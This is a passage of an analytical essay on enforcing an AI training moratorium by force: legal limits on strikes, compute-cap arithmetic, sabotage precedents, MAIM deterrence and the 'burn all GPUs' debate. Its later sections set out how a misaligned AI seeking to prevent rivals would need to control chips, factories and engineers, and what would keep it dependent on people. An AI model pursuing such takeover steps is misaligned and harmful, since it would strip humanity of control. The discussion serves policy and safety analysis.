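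The state's purpose is harder to establish. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes that unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. But this state hasn't trained anything yet. Its chips break a separate rule on clusters, which the presumption doesn't mention. A member that wanted to strike during construction would therefore need evidence that the state "imminently intends" to do forbidden work. An intercepted plan for a large training run would be strong evidence of this, unlike a photograph of cooling towers.

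Waiting for proof is risky under a low cap. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, the finished cluster would do 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s:

- 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in both drafts: 14 hours
- 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper estimate for leading models of early 2025: 58 days
- 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap: 19 months

Even if the state were a member, it would have five days to explain itself and another 24 hours to admit inspectors. In those six days the cluster could do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap, and more if the council took time to decide. Under Aguirre's cap, by contrast, governments would have more than a year after the cluster started running to negotiate or apply sanctions.

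If the state broke the cap in 14 hours, the run would probably produce a weaker model than those anyone can already download, and it would not produce a superintelligence. One member might therefore see an emergency that justified an immediate attack, while another saw the same evidence as a reason for months of talks. Article XII would allow the first member to act alone.

It would also have to choose how to attack. Hackers can't do much to chips that haven't been switched on. Wrecking the electrical transformers or cooling equipment might delay the project with few deaths, while bombing the building would destroy more chips and perhaps kill the staff. If the site shared a power supply with a hospital, the attacker would also have to weigh the effect on the hospital, but the text allows it to put the mission first.

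The other proposals handle the case differently. Under Miotti's treaty, members would report the state to the Security Council and investigate. Under a literal reading of Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, states would be ready to strike over the construction alone, although his later example puts a diplomatic warning first.

### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Carayannis and Draper identify two exceptions, self-defense and military measures endorsed by the Security Council. The ban on threats is awkward for the moratorium's drafters, who rely on warning violators in advance, because a threat is generally illegal if carrying it out would be illegal.

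Article XII relies on self-defense. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", but Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act earlier. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. According to the law firm ARROWS's guide *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, a pre-emptive strike is lawful only if the threat is imminent and the response is necessary and proportionate.

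A strike on a half-built data center would almost certainly fail the test of imminence. Nobody has launched an attack, the owners may not intend one, and the dangerous model may be years away or never work. The drafters could reply that once superintelligence is imminent in the usual sense, it will be too late to defend anyone. That is a serious argument for changing the law. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, similarly wants international law to deal with disruptive military technologies while states are still developing them. But the argument doesn't show that the law already permits such a strike.

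The best-known precedent also counts against the drafters' view. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor and claimed self-defense, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Yudkowsky cites the raid as a precedent for attacking a country outside an agreement. It shows that states sometimes carry out such attacks, but it doesn't establish that international law permits them.

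Cyber sabotage faces fewer legal obstacles. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that the great majority of operations against a rival's AI would probably not count as a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defense. Other restraints on how states treat one another would still apply. Even Stuxnet's legal status is unsettled, since many lawyers argue that it was a use of force but no state has officially said so.

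A treaty can't remove these obstacles to using force against a state that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Members could promise one another not to call a strike aggression, but the country they bombed would have made no such promise and could itself claim self-defense. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties. Force against a member would be easier to defend because that state agreed to Article XII when it joined, though it might well withdraw its consent before an attack.

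The Security Council could solve the problem of consent. If it found that the cluster threatened international peace, it could order any UN member to shut the cluster down and authorize force if the state refused. It would not have to wait for an imminent attack. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its authority doesn't depend on the nuclear treaty. Under Article XII, members are to appeal to the Security Council when there is time, but they can act without its approval.

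That approval would be hard to get even if Washington and Beijing agreed, because Russia, Britain or France could veto it. Powerful states have often used force without it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks ended with both sides agreeing to continue. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the attack as part of a pattern that is weakening the legal limits on force. The attack suggests that a "last resort" clause may do little to restrain a government that decides for itself when talks have failed.

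Even if the Security Council had authorized force, the laws of war would limit which targets could be attacked. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and most AI data centers are commercial buildings. After Iran struck Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, Buzatu (2026) argued in *Bombing Clouds* that a commercial data center may qualify as a military objective in some circumstances if it supports military AI. A site that trains a dangerous model for a private company and has no link to any armed force would be much harder to classify that way.

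## Whether force could uphold the cap

Even a lawful strike could fail to stop a training run. Force could probably delay a large, known project in a state that has no nuclear weapons and can't make its own chips. It would do much less to uphold the strictest cap, because a few hundred surviving chips could be enough to exceed it. Force is also hardest to use against the two leading developers, the United States and China.

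### What a strike has to achieve

An attack on a data center prevents a forbidden model only if all of the following hold:

- The attacker knows where the chips are.
- The attacker is right about what they are for.
- The attack comes before training ends.
- The owner can't soon repair the damage or train somewhere else.
- No copy of the model survives elsewhere.
- The target state doesn't respond with something worse than the violation.

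If each of these had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be only 53 percent (own calculation).

Finding the target is the easiest condition to meet for large sites, since outsiders can probably locate most unhidden sites above 10 MW. But if governments bomb the sites that satellites can see, owners have a reason to build smaller ones or hide them.

A site's purpose is harder to confirm, especially if a state outside the agreement refuses inspections. A plain limit on FLOP helps a little, because the attacker needs evidence only of a training run above the limit and doesn't have to predict the model's capabilities.

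How early a government would have to attack depends on the cap. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass the low cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours, and no government is likely to detect a run, agree on what it means and attack in that time. To defend that cap by force, a government would have to attack before training began, when it has the least evidence of what the owner intends.

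The low cap also makes it much harder for an attack to do enough damage. The table shows how long the same cluster would need if an attack destroyed part of it and the owner restarted the remaining chips (own calculation).

| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 50 percent | 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
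| 90 percent | 2,000 | 6 days | 16 years |
| 99 percent | 200 | 58 days | 158 years |

An attack that destroyed nine chips in ten would be a great success under the highest cap and would hardly matter under the lowest.

The owner may also buy new chips. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training to another one. How long the damage lasts therefore depends mostly on the supply of chips. A non-party under a working embargo might need years to replace 20,000 chips. The United States, by contrast, has many other data centers, and China has its own chip industry.

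Destroying the hardware may not erase the training done on it. An owner who keeps the latest checkpoint in another building loses the chips but can later resume the run from that point. A finished model can also survive if a copy is stored elsewhere.

### Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

No government is known to have bombed a data center to stop AI training. Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest comparison, because those programs also rely on large buildings, specialized equipment and technology with peaceful uses.

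On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started running. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when a US-led coalition went to war with it in 1991. Defenders of the raid give it some of the credit. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, that French technicians and international inspectors were watching it, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a much bigger program in secret. Inspectors uncovered that program after the war. It employed thousands of people, used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, and might have produced a bomb within a few years.

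The argument over whether Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor slowed or sped up Iraq's nuclear weapons program may never be settled, because nobody can show what Iraq would have done without it. But the raid left Iraq's government and scientists in place, and they switched to a method that was easier to hide. An AI developer could do the same by moving from one large site to many small ones.

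Israel's attack on a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007 had a better result. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had reportedly relied on North Korean help, so it was more like a state that has to import all its AI chips.

Sabotage has a weaker record. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay on deterrence by sabotage, David Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. If sabotage disabled 11 percent of the chips in a 90-day training run, the remaining chips would finish it in about 101 days (own calculation). This figure leaves out the time the victim would lose looking for the fault.

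Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. President Trump said the American attack had obliterated them. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated one to two years in early July. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Eight months after the June strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

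The strikes also left other governments knowing less about what remained. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. A moratorium would face the same problem if one member bombed another, since the victim would probably expel the inspectors. A saved model checkpoint would also be far easier to move and hide than that much uranium.

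### Attacks on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 war with Iran also produced the first good evidence of what happens when someone attacks a commercial data center. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

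Iranian drones knocked two of the three separate zones in AWS's UAE region offline. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places the water used to put out fires did further damage, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

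Recovery was slow. On 3 March, Moho Amer counted three fully restored AWS services and more than a dozen still disrupted, in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged", Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 24 March, the company said that drone attacks in the region had disrupted its Bahrain service and that it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

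Even drones can disrupt a large data center for days, and probably longer, which would be enough to interrupt a training run. But AWS customers could carry on in other countries, and so could an AI developer with access to chips abroad. The effect on banks and payments also shows that an attack on a shared data center can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Attacking an isolated site used only for training would do less of this harm.

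Iran launched these drones in response to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before. Iran hit private facilities in two neighboring countries and threatened more data centers in the region. A coalition that bombed an adversary's AI chips should expect retaliation against its own chips, including those located in countries that had no part in the attack.

### Deterrence without a treaty

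Threats of sabotage might restrain AI development even if states never agree on a cap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this is already happening between the great powers, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

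A crash project by the United States to build superintelligence would threaten China's survival whether or not the United States kept control of the result. Losing control might destroy China along with everyone else, and keeping it could let the United States dominate China permanently. China would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. The United States, expecting this, would have little reason to start, and the same reasoning would restrain China from starting its own.

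Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the saboteur has the advantage. No defense can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating responses to a rival's AI project. A state would begin by spying, then move to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To make the standoff safer, it recommends that states tell one another what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It predicts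 that the standoff would buy time for cooperation and argues that it should not last for decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating, and that without the threat of force some states would break their promises. This is a good objection to a pause based on trust, but it applies much less to the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which came out eight months later and includes inspections and force.

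### What the critics say, and the reply

Much of the criticism concerns the red line, the point at which a state would respond. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it where a fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement, which his paper calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI's Abecassis thinks this is as late as anyone could wait. AI is taking over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and foreign spies have less information than they do.

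He also finds the argument for inspections circular. A state is supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a precise threat until it knows what the rival is doing, which is what the inspections were meant to reveal.

A second problem is that sabotage mostly causes delay. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival regret succeeding. Sabotage that can't guarantee failure is weak denial, and a government that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay. The deterring state would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war. In the tabletop exercises he knew of, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept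 going more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

Nuclear deterrence is also a poor model, because it makes waiting safe in a way that an AI race does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay:

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here V* is the smallest gain from victory that would justify attacking, I is the cost of the attack, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation. If the cost of the attack is negligible and π is 10 percent, the gain would have to be at least nine times the damage. A state that waits is fairly safe, because its rival faces the same calculation. But holding back doesn't protect a state in an AI race, because the state that finishes second may get almost nothing, and it suffers the same catastrophe if the leader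 loses control of its AI. MAIM is meant to restore a penalty for moving first.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr doubts that the threat of force is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack might also race to build superintelligence first. Each side would watch the other for a danger sign that nobody can define, a situation he and two RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. His case is weaker if automated research suddenly speeds up progress.

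Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project early, so a state doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who sabotaged it. They also think a vague red line can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

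They say that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to go ahead, because that government would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by how it reacted to small acts of sabotage. They blame the danger of war on the race to superintelligence, which would exist even without MAIM.

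They may be right about that last point, but it doesn't show that threats make the race safer. Their comparison, from September 2025, is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Five months later those efforts led to a second, much wider war.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these personal judgments give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

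Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the pressures toward preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people. According to a later abstract, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, though a state is somewhat more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The low likelihood of war is a problem for any plan that relies on states attacking to stop a dangerous project.

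### How MAIM differs from enforcing a treaty

MAIM would not uphold a cap. It gives a state reason to sabotage a rival that is pulling far ahead. If the United States and China stayed roughly level, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other, and both could pass 10²⁷ FLOP. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, a balance between two countries that are both building one offers little protection.

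A treaty also helps the enforcer by replacing a vague red line with a number, putting inspectors in place before a crisis, and cutting off the supply of new chips so that damage from an attack takes longer to repair. MIRI's Abecassis suggests strengthening deterrence by moving the red line back to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. These are much easier to observe than progress in automating research, and MIRI's agreement already controls them. However, a state would then have to threaten force over an activity that might be harmless, which would make the threat harder to believe.

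MAIM requires no signed agreement, so it could operate while governments are still far from reaching one. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a route to a treaty, because states that fear sabotage have a reason to open their data centers to inspection. But as Daley observes, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading state believes it can win a permanent advantage, it may prefer secrecy and better defenses.

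MAIM and treaty enforcement both depend on data centers staying easy to attack, but some of MAIM's critics want to make them harder to attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and protect parts of its AI infrastructure and promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry. These measures might reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would leave the enforcers of a later moratorium with more sites to find and fewer that anyone could disable.

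Technical progress could also weaken deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Better algorithms and distributed training would eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving the missiles without an obvious target.

### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States attacked them. Even against such states, fear of retaliation can deter an attack. In 1994 the US government considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have devastated South Korea.

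Yudkowsky accepts some risk of nuclear war to stop a forbidden training run because he thinks the run is more dangerous. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while a superintelligence that nobody controls might not. Whether that justifies a particular attack depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the site really houses a forbidden project
- q, the chance that the project would lead to human extinction if left alone
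- s, the chance that the attack would prevent this
- w, the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war
- k, how bad a nuclear war is as a fraction of how bad extinction is.

If these are independent, the attack reduces expected harm when p × q × s is greater than w × k. The values below are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Assumptions | p | q | s | w | k | Harm prevented | Harm risked |
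|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, very dangerous project | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.005 |
| Moderate on both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Moderate, nuclear war counts for more | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Moderate danger, weak evidence | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The attack looks clearly justified in the first row. The case in the second row is close, and changing either the evidence or the weight given to nuclear war reverses the result.

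Much of the disagreement about k is moral. Someone who counts only people alive today might say that a war killing half of humanity is half as bad as extinction. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might choose a far smaller number, because survivors could rebuild. Delaney makes a similar point when he compares an escalating war, a negotiated slowdown and an unopposed American race. He writes that if aligning superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause, forcing one may justify some strikes and some risk of escalation, but if nuclear winter is bad enough and strikes make it likely enough, avoiding war comes first.

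Supporters of strikes can easily overestimate q and s. The 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite is for AI as a whole, and most individual projects would contribute much less. If another country would build the same system a year later, destroying one data center delays the system by only that year. Nuclear powers have attacked each other's territory too rarely to give anyone a good basis for estimating w. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suspect that China's leaders would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war.

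Uncertain evidence is the strongest reason to think that attacking suspected sites could be more dangerous than the violations it is meant to stop. Suppose one suspicious site in a hundred houses a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies identify nine out of ten of these but also wrongly accuse one in twenty of the innocent sites. If a government bombed every accused site, only about 15 percent of its targets would be real violations (own calculation; last row of the table). If each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, ten attacks would have about a 40 percent chance of starting at least one.

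The defenders' best answer is that a believable threat rarely has to be carried out. If every government knew that a secret project would lead to an attack, most wouldn't start one. But the threat works only if states that comply expect to be safe from attack. A government that expects to be bombed by mistake has less reason to comply and more reason to hide its data centers and put its forces on alert.

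Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. During such a crisis, Chinese or American leaders might interpret sabotage of a data center as the start of a larger attack.

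Inspectors could raise p close to certainty before anyone had to decide whether to use force, and could clear most innocent sites. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favors MAIM. But a nuclear-armed state determined to cheat could expel the inspectors, and other governments would then have to act on the inspectors' last findings.

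## How the demands change when the actor is not a coalition of states

A coalition of states has to win other governments' consent, prove its honesty to rivals and keep useful AI running. A single state or an AI trying to stop new AI could ignore some of these demands. It would still face hidden chips, better algorithms and people who know how to build AI, and it would get less help with them. An AI trying to prevent rivals could also only start once a dangerous model already existed, and it would need chips itself.

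### From the treaties to other actors

The treaty drafts describe in detail how to stop AI development, so they might also show what anyone else with that aim would have to do. The argument would run like this:

1. The treaties list what someone has to control to stop new AI, mainly chips, chip factories, training runs and research.
2. The list follows from how developers build AI, whoever is trying to stop them.
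3. So every actor that wants no new AI built faces the same list.

This matters for judging how dangerous a misaligned AI would be, meaning one that pursues goals nobody intended. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently capable one might deliberately cause human extinction, for example to stop people from making powerful competing AIs. If controlling a few factories were enough to prevent that, it would have a much weaker reason to harm everyone.

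The first premise is only partly true, because many of the treaties' provisions matter only to a treaty. The United States and China would each run their own verification because neither trusts the other. Many other rules exist because the drafters want people to keep using today's AI. Of the 34 kinds of measures that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals, 15 serve to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules. An actor that switched the chips off would need few of those 15.

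The treaties are meant to prevent superintelligence and would let anyone train a small model without permission, which might not satisfy an actor that wanted no new AI at all. They also assume that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous just to run.

The second premise holds up better. Training a frontier model takes chips, whoever forbids it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe three enforcement tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They explicitly leave open who would do the enforcing, and the tasks are the same for any enforcer, though their difficulty varies. An outsider, for instance, can't count on access to a host country's airspace or electricity records. Nobody knows how well a highly capable AI could search, so the detection limits that apply to human inspectors may not apply to it.

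Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A developer needs chips, algorithms and skilled people, so an actor that completely removed any one of them could leave the others alone. The treaties partially restrict several ingredients because their drafters are unwilling or unable to eliminate one. Scher and colleagues would preserve AI chips and factories mainly so that people can keep using existing AI. An actor that didn't care about that could eliminate the chips and factories.

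The three actors therefore face overlapping lists of demands, with different items at the top.

| Demand | Treaty coalition | One powerful state | Misaligned AI that wants no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of other governments | Essential | Not required, but they may resist | Not required, but nearly all would resist |
| Proof that the rules hold | Must convince distrustful members | Must convince only itself | Must convince only itself |
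| Civilian uses of AI | Spared as far as possible | Probably spared at home | Spared only if useful to it |
| Help from host governments | Members owe it | Only from allies | None it could rely on |
| Hidden capacity | Chips that could break the cap | The same, mostly abroad | Also the few chips that could run an existing rival |
| Better algorithms | A problem for as long as the halt lasts | The same | A problem for as long as people can do research |
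| People's knowledge | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | The same, many of them abroad | Possibly anyone who could learn |
| How long | Until AI can be built safely, perhaps decades | As long as it fears foreign AI | No natural end |
| Chips of its own | Useful | Useful | Essential |

### One state acting alone

A state acting alone would not need a council, and nobody could veto its decisions or send inspectors into its military data centers. The United States is the obvious candidate, since American data centers hold most of the world's AI chips. But as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and many of those chips would be out of American reach.

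Because of the supply chain, an American government acting alone to stop the production of AI chips would also need cooperation from at least Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, or would have to coerce them. South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

Other countries would also have time to prepare. Barnett expects that governments anticipating a worldwide ban might stockpile chips, and that researchers might move to states that are hard to monitor. The lone state would risk falling behind if it stopped its own AI development too, but if it continued, other governments would have good reason to see the ban as an attempt to dominate them. Barnett concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, because a government will hold back for long only if it knows its rivals are doing the same.

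The demand for consent remains in a different form when a state acts alone. The state no longer has to negotiate for consent, but it has to overcome the resistance of governments that haven't consented, and those governments control most of the places where hidden chips might be.

### An AI that wants no rivals

An AI capable of enforcing such a ban would be a catastrophically dangerous model in Barnett's sense, so the treaties would already have failed at their main goal. Other developers would probably have models not far behind it, and its own developer would have saved copies from different stages of training, which people could retrain to oppose it. Since a few chips are enough to run a finished model, the AI would have to guard against hidden clusters much smaller than those that threaten a treaty.

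A misaligned AI enforcing a halt would also have no obvious point at which to stop. Success in alignment research would help to end a halt imposed by treaty, but it would threaten a misaligned AI, because people could then build a powerful AI that was on their side.

The task might still get easier with time. An AI that was far enough ahead might not need to prevent every new model, because it could deal with a weaker rival when one appeared. It would then only have to notice dangerous projects early, which is less demanding than preventing all AI research. How long it could safely wait would depend on how quickly a new model could catch up, which is as uncertain for the AI as it is for governments.

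If the actor were an AI, its need for chips would limit what it could do, at least at first. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity and make the spare parts for those plants. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of that supply chain depends on skills that engineers learn on the job and never write down, and that other companies have found hard to copy.

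An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice. AI Impacts expects that it would be much easier for people to notice an AI learning to make semiconductors than to notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the right people to keep working, but there are many of them, in many countries. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. One without them might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to seek power or remove rivals.

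Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to rebuild the chip industry. If an AI destroyed the industry and needed that long to rebuild it, the chips it was running on would wear out years before it could replace them. It could avoid this by stockpiling spares, learning to run on fewer chips or rebuilding much faster than people could.

A reader of the AI Impacts post replied that the AI would certainly need people for some time, but that the post does little to show how long. The reader thinks the post overstates the obstacles because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's side. Yudkowsky thinks the delay would be short. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from June 2022, he argues that a sufficiently capable AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure. Nobody has tested either view, and they lead to very different expectations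 about what an AI would do in its first years.

If AI Impacts is right, an AI that wanted no rivals would for a while resemble a treaty coalition in some ways. It would want chip factories to keep running, and would need to control where the chips went and what people used them for. It would also depend on chip engineers, who are among the people best able to help build a rival. That dependence would protect people only until the AI could run the industry itself.

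### "Burn all GPUs"

*AGI Ruin* also contains the best-known example of an AI that stops all others. Yudkowsky imagines an AI built to destroy every GPU in the world. It would act for its developers, who would want to prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone.

The example comes from an argument Yudkowsky made in 2022. He thought that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, and that weaker and weaker groups would follow as hardware and algorithms improved. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argued, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere on Earth. He therefore thought that whoever first had a powerful AI under control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents others from building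 a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky used the example of burning all GPUs to show how powerful such an AI would have to be. He argued that no weak, safe system could do the job. If one could, people could probably already do it themselves, and they can't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. He also tested AI safety proposals by asking how the proposed method could align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He found that many proposals failed because the system would be either too weak for the task or too powerful for the method.

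He wrote that he didn't advocate the plan. To find every GPU, the AI would have to operate in an extremely complicated environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He also thought that every action he knew of that would work was too far outside accepted politics to discuss openly, so he chose one he could honestly disown. He called it "a mild overestimate" of what would be necessary, and conceded that if it weren't an overestimate, it would be the right answer.

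Destroying the GPUs once would also not be enough for long. Yudkowsky's example is about stopping a disaster that would otherwise come in six months or three years. If the factories survived and made even a million AI chips a year, they would replace the 130 chips needed for the strictest cap in a little over an hour, and the 130,000 needed for the highest in about seven weeks (own calculation). To keep new AI from being built, the AI would also have to stop the factories or keep destroying new chips.

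The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI might well disempower humanity but thought it was misguided to search for a single decisive act. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research, showing convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and taking up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need to grow quickly.

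Christiano also objected that an AI company strong enough to restrict the world's computers could just as easily impose a new political order. Existing states would correctly see such a company as a threat to their survival, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how forcefully they would respond. He considered ordinary policy work more promising. A worldwide restriction on computers would be an unusual political success, but he thought its probability was still much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

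This objection shows that an actor can have a narrow aim and still need very broad power to achieve it. The company in the example wants only to remove a type of hardware, but to do so it has to be able to overrule every government and enter every building. Other people would have to trust it not to use that power for anything else.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch argued that an AI company intending to destroy everyone else's GPUs would create problems before it acted. Its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would rush to act first. The company would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders, and its own chief executive might come to fear them. Critch preferred that many states and companies each make part of the change. His example was a much more secure internet with a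 network of devices that could physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this only sounded less frightening because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening all such plans are. Another commenter asked what the network would do if it were based in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong. Critch has the better case about who should act, since a company with a secret plan for the whole world would make everyone more dangerous to one another. But spreading the work over many institutions doesn't reduce the amount of monitoring needed, and Yudkowsky was right to ask for details.

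A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post, thought that even if people could in principle understand an AI's design for destroying GPUs, they might need months or years to check, before approving it, that it would attack only GPUs and not people or the AI's own off switch. The developers might not have that long if rivals were close behind. The commenter also thought that a treaty would help a great deal, and that without one somebody in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build the dangerous system.

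Yudkowsky was calling for an international halt within a year of writing *AGI Ruin*. MIRI's agreement would restrict both chips and algorithms, so it is in effect an attempt to meet his 2022 condition for lifting the time limit, through governments and without a powerful AI.

### One industry or all of society

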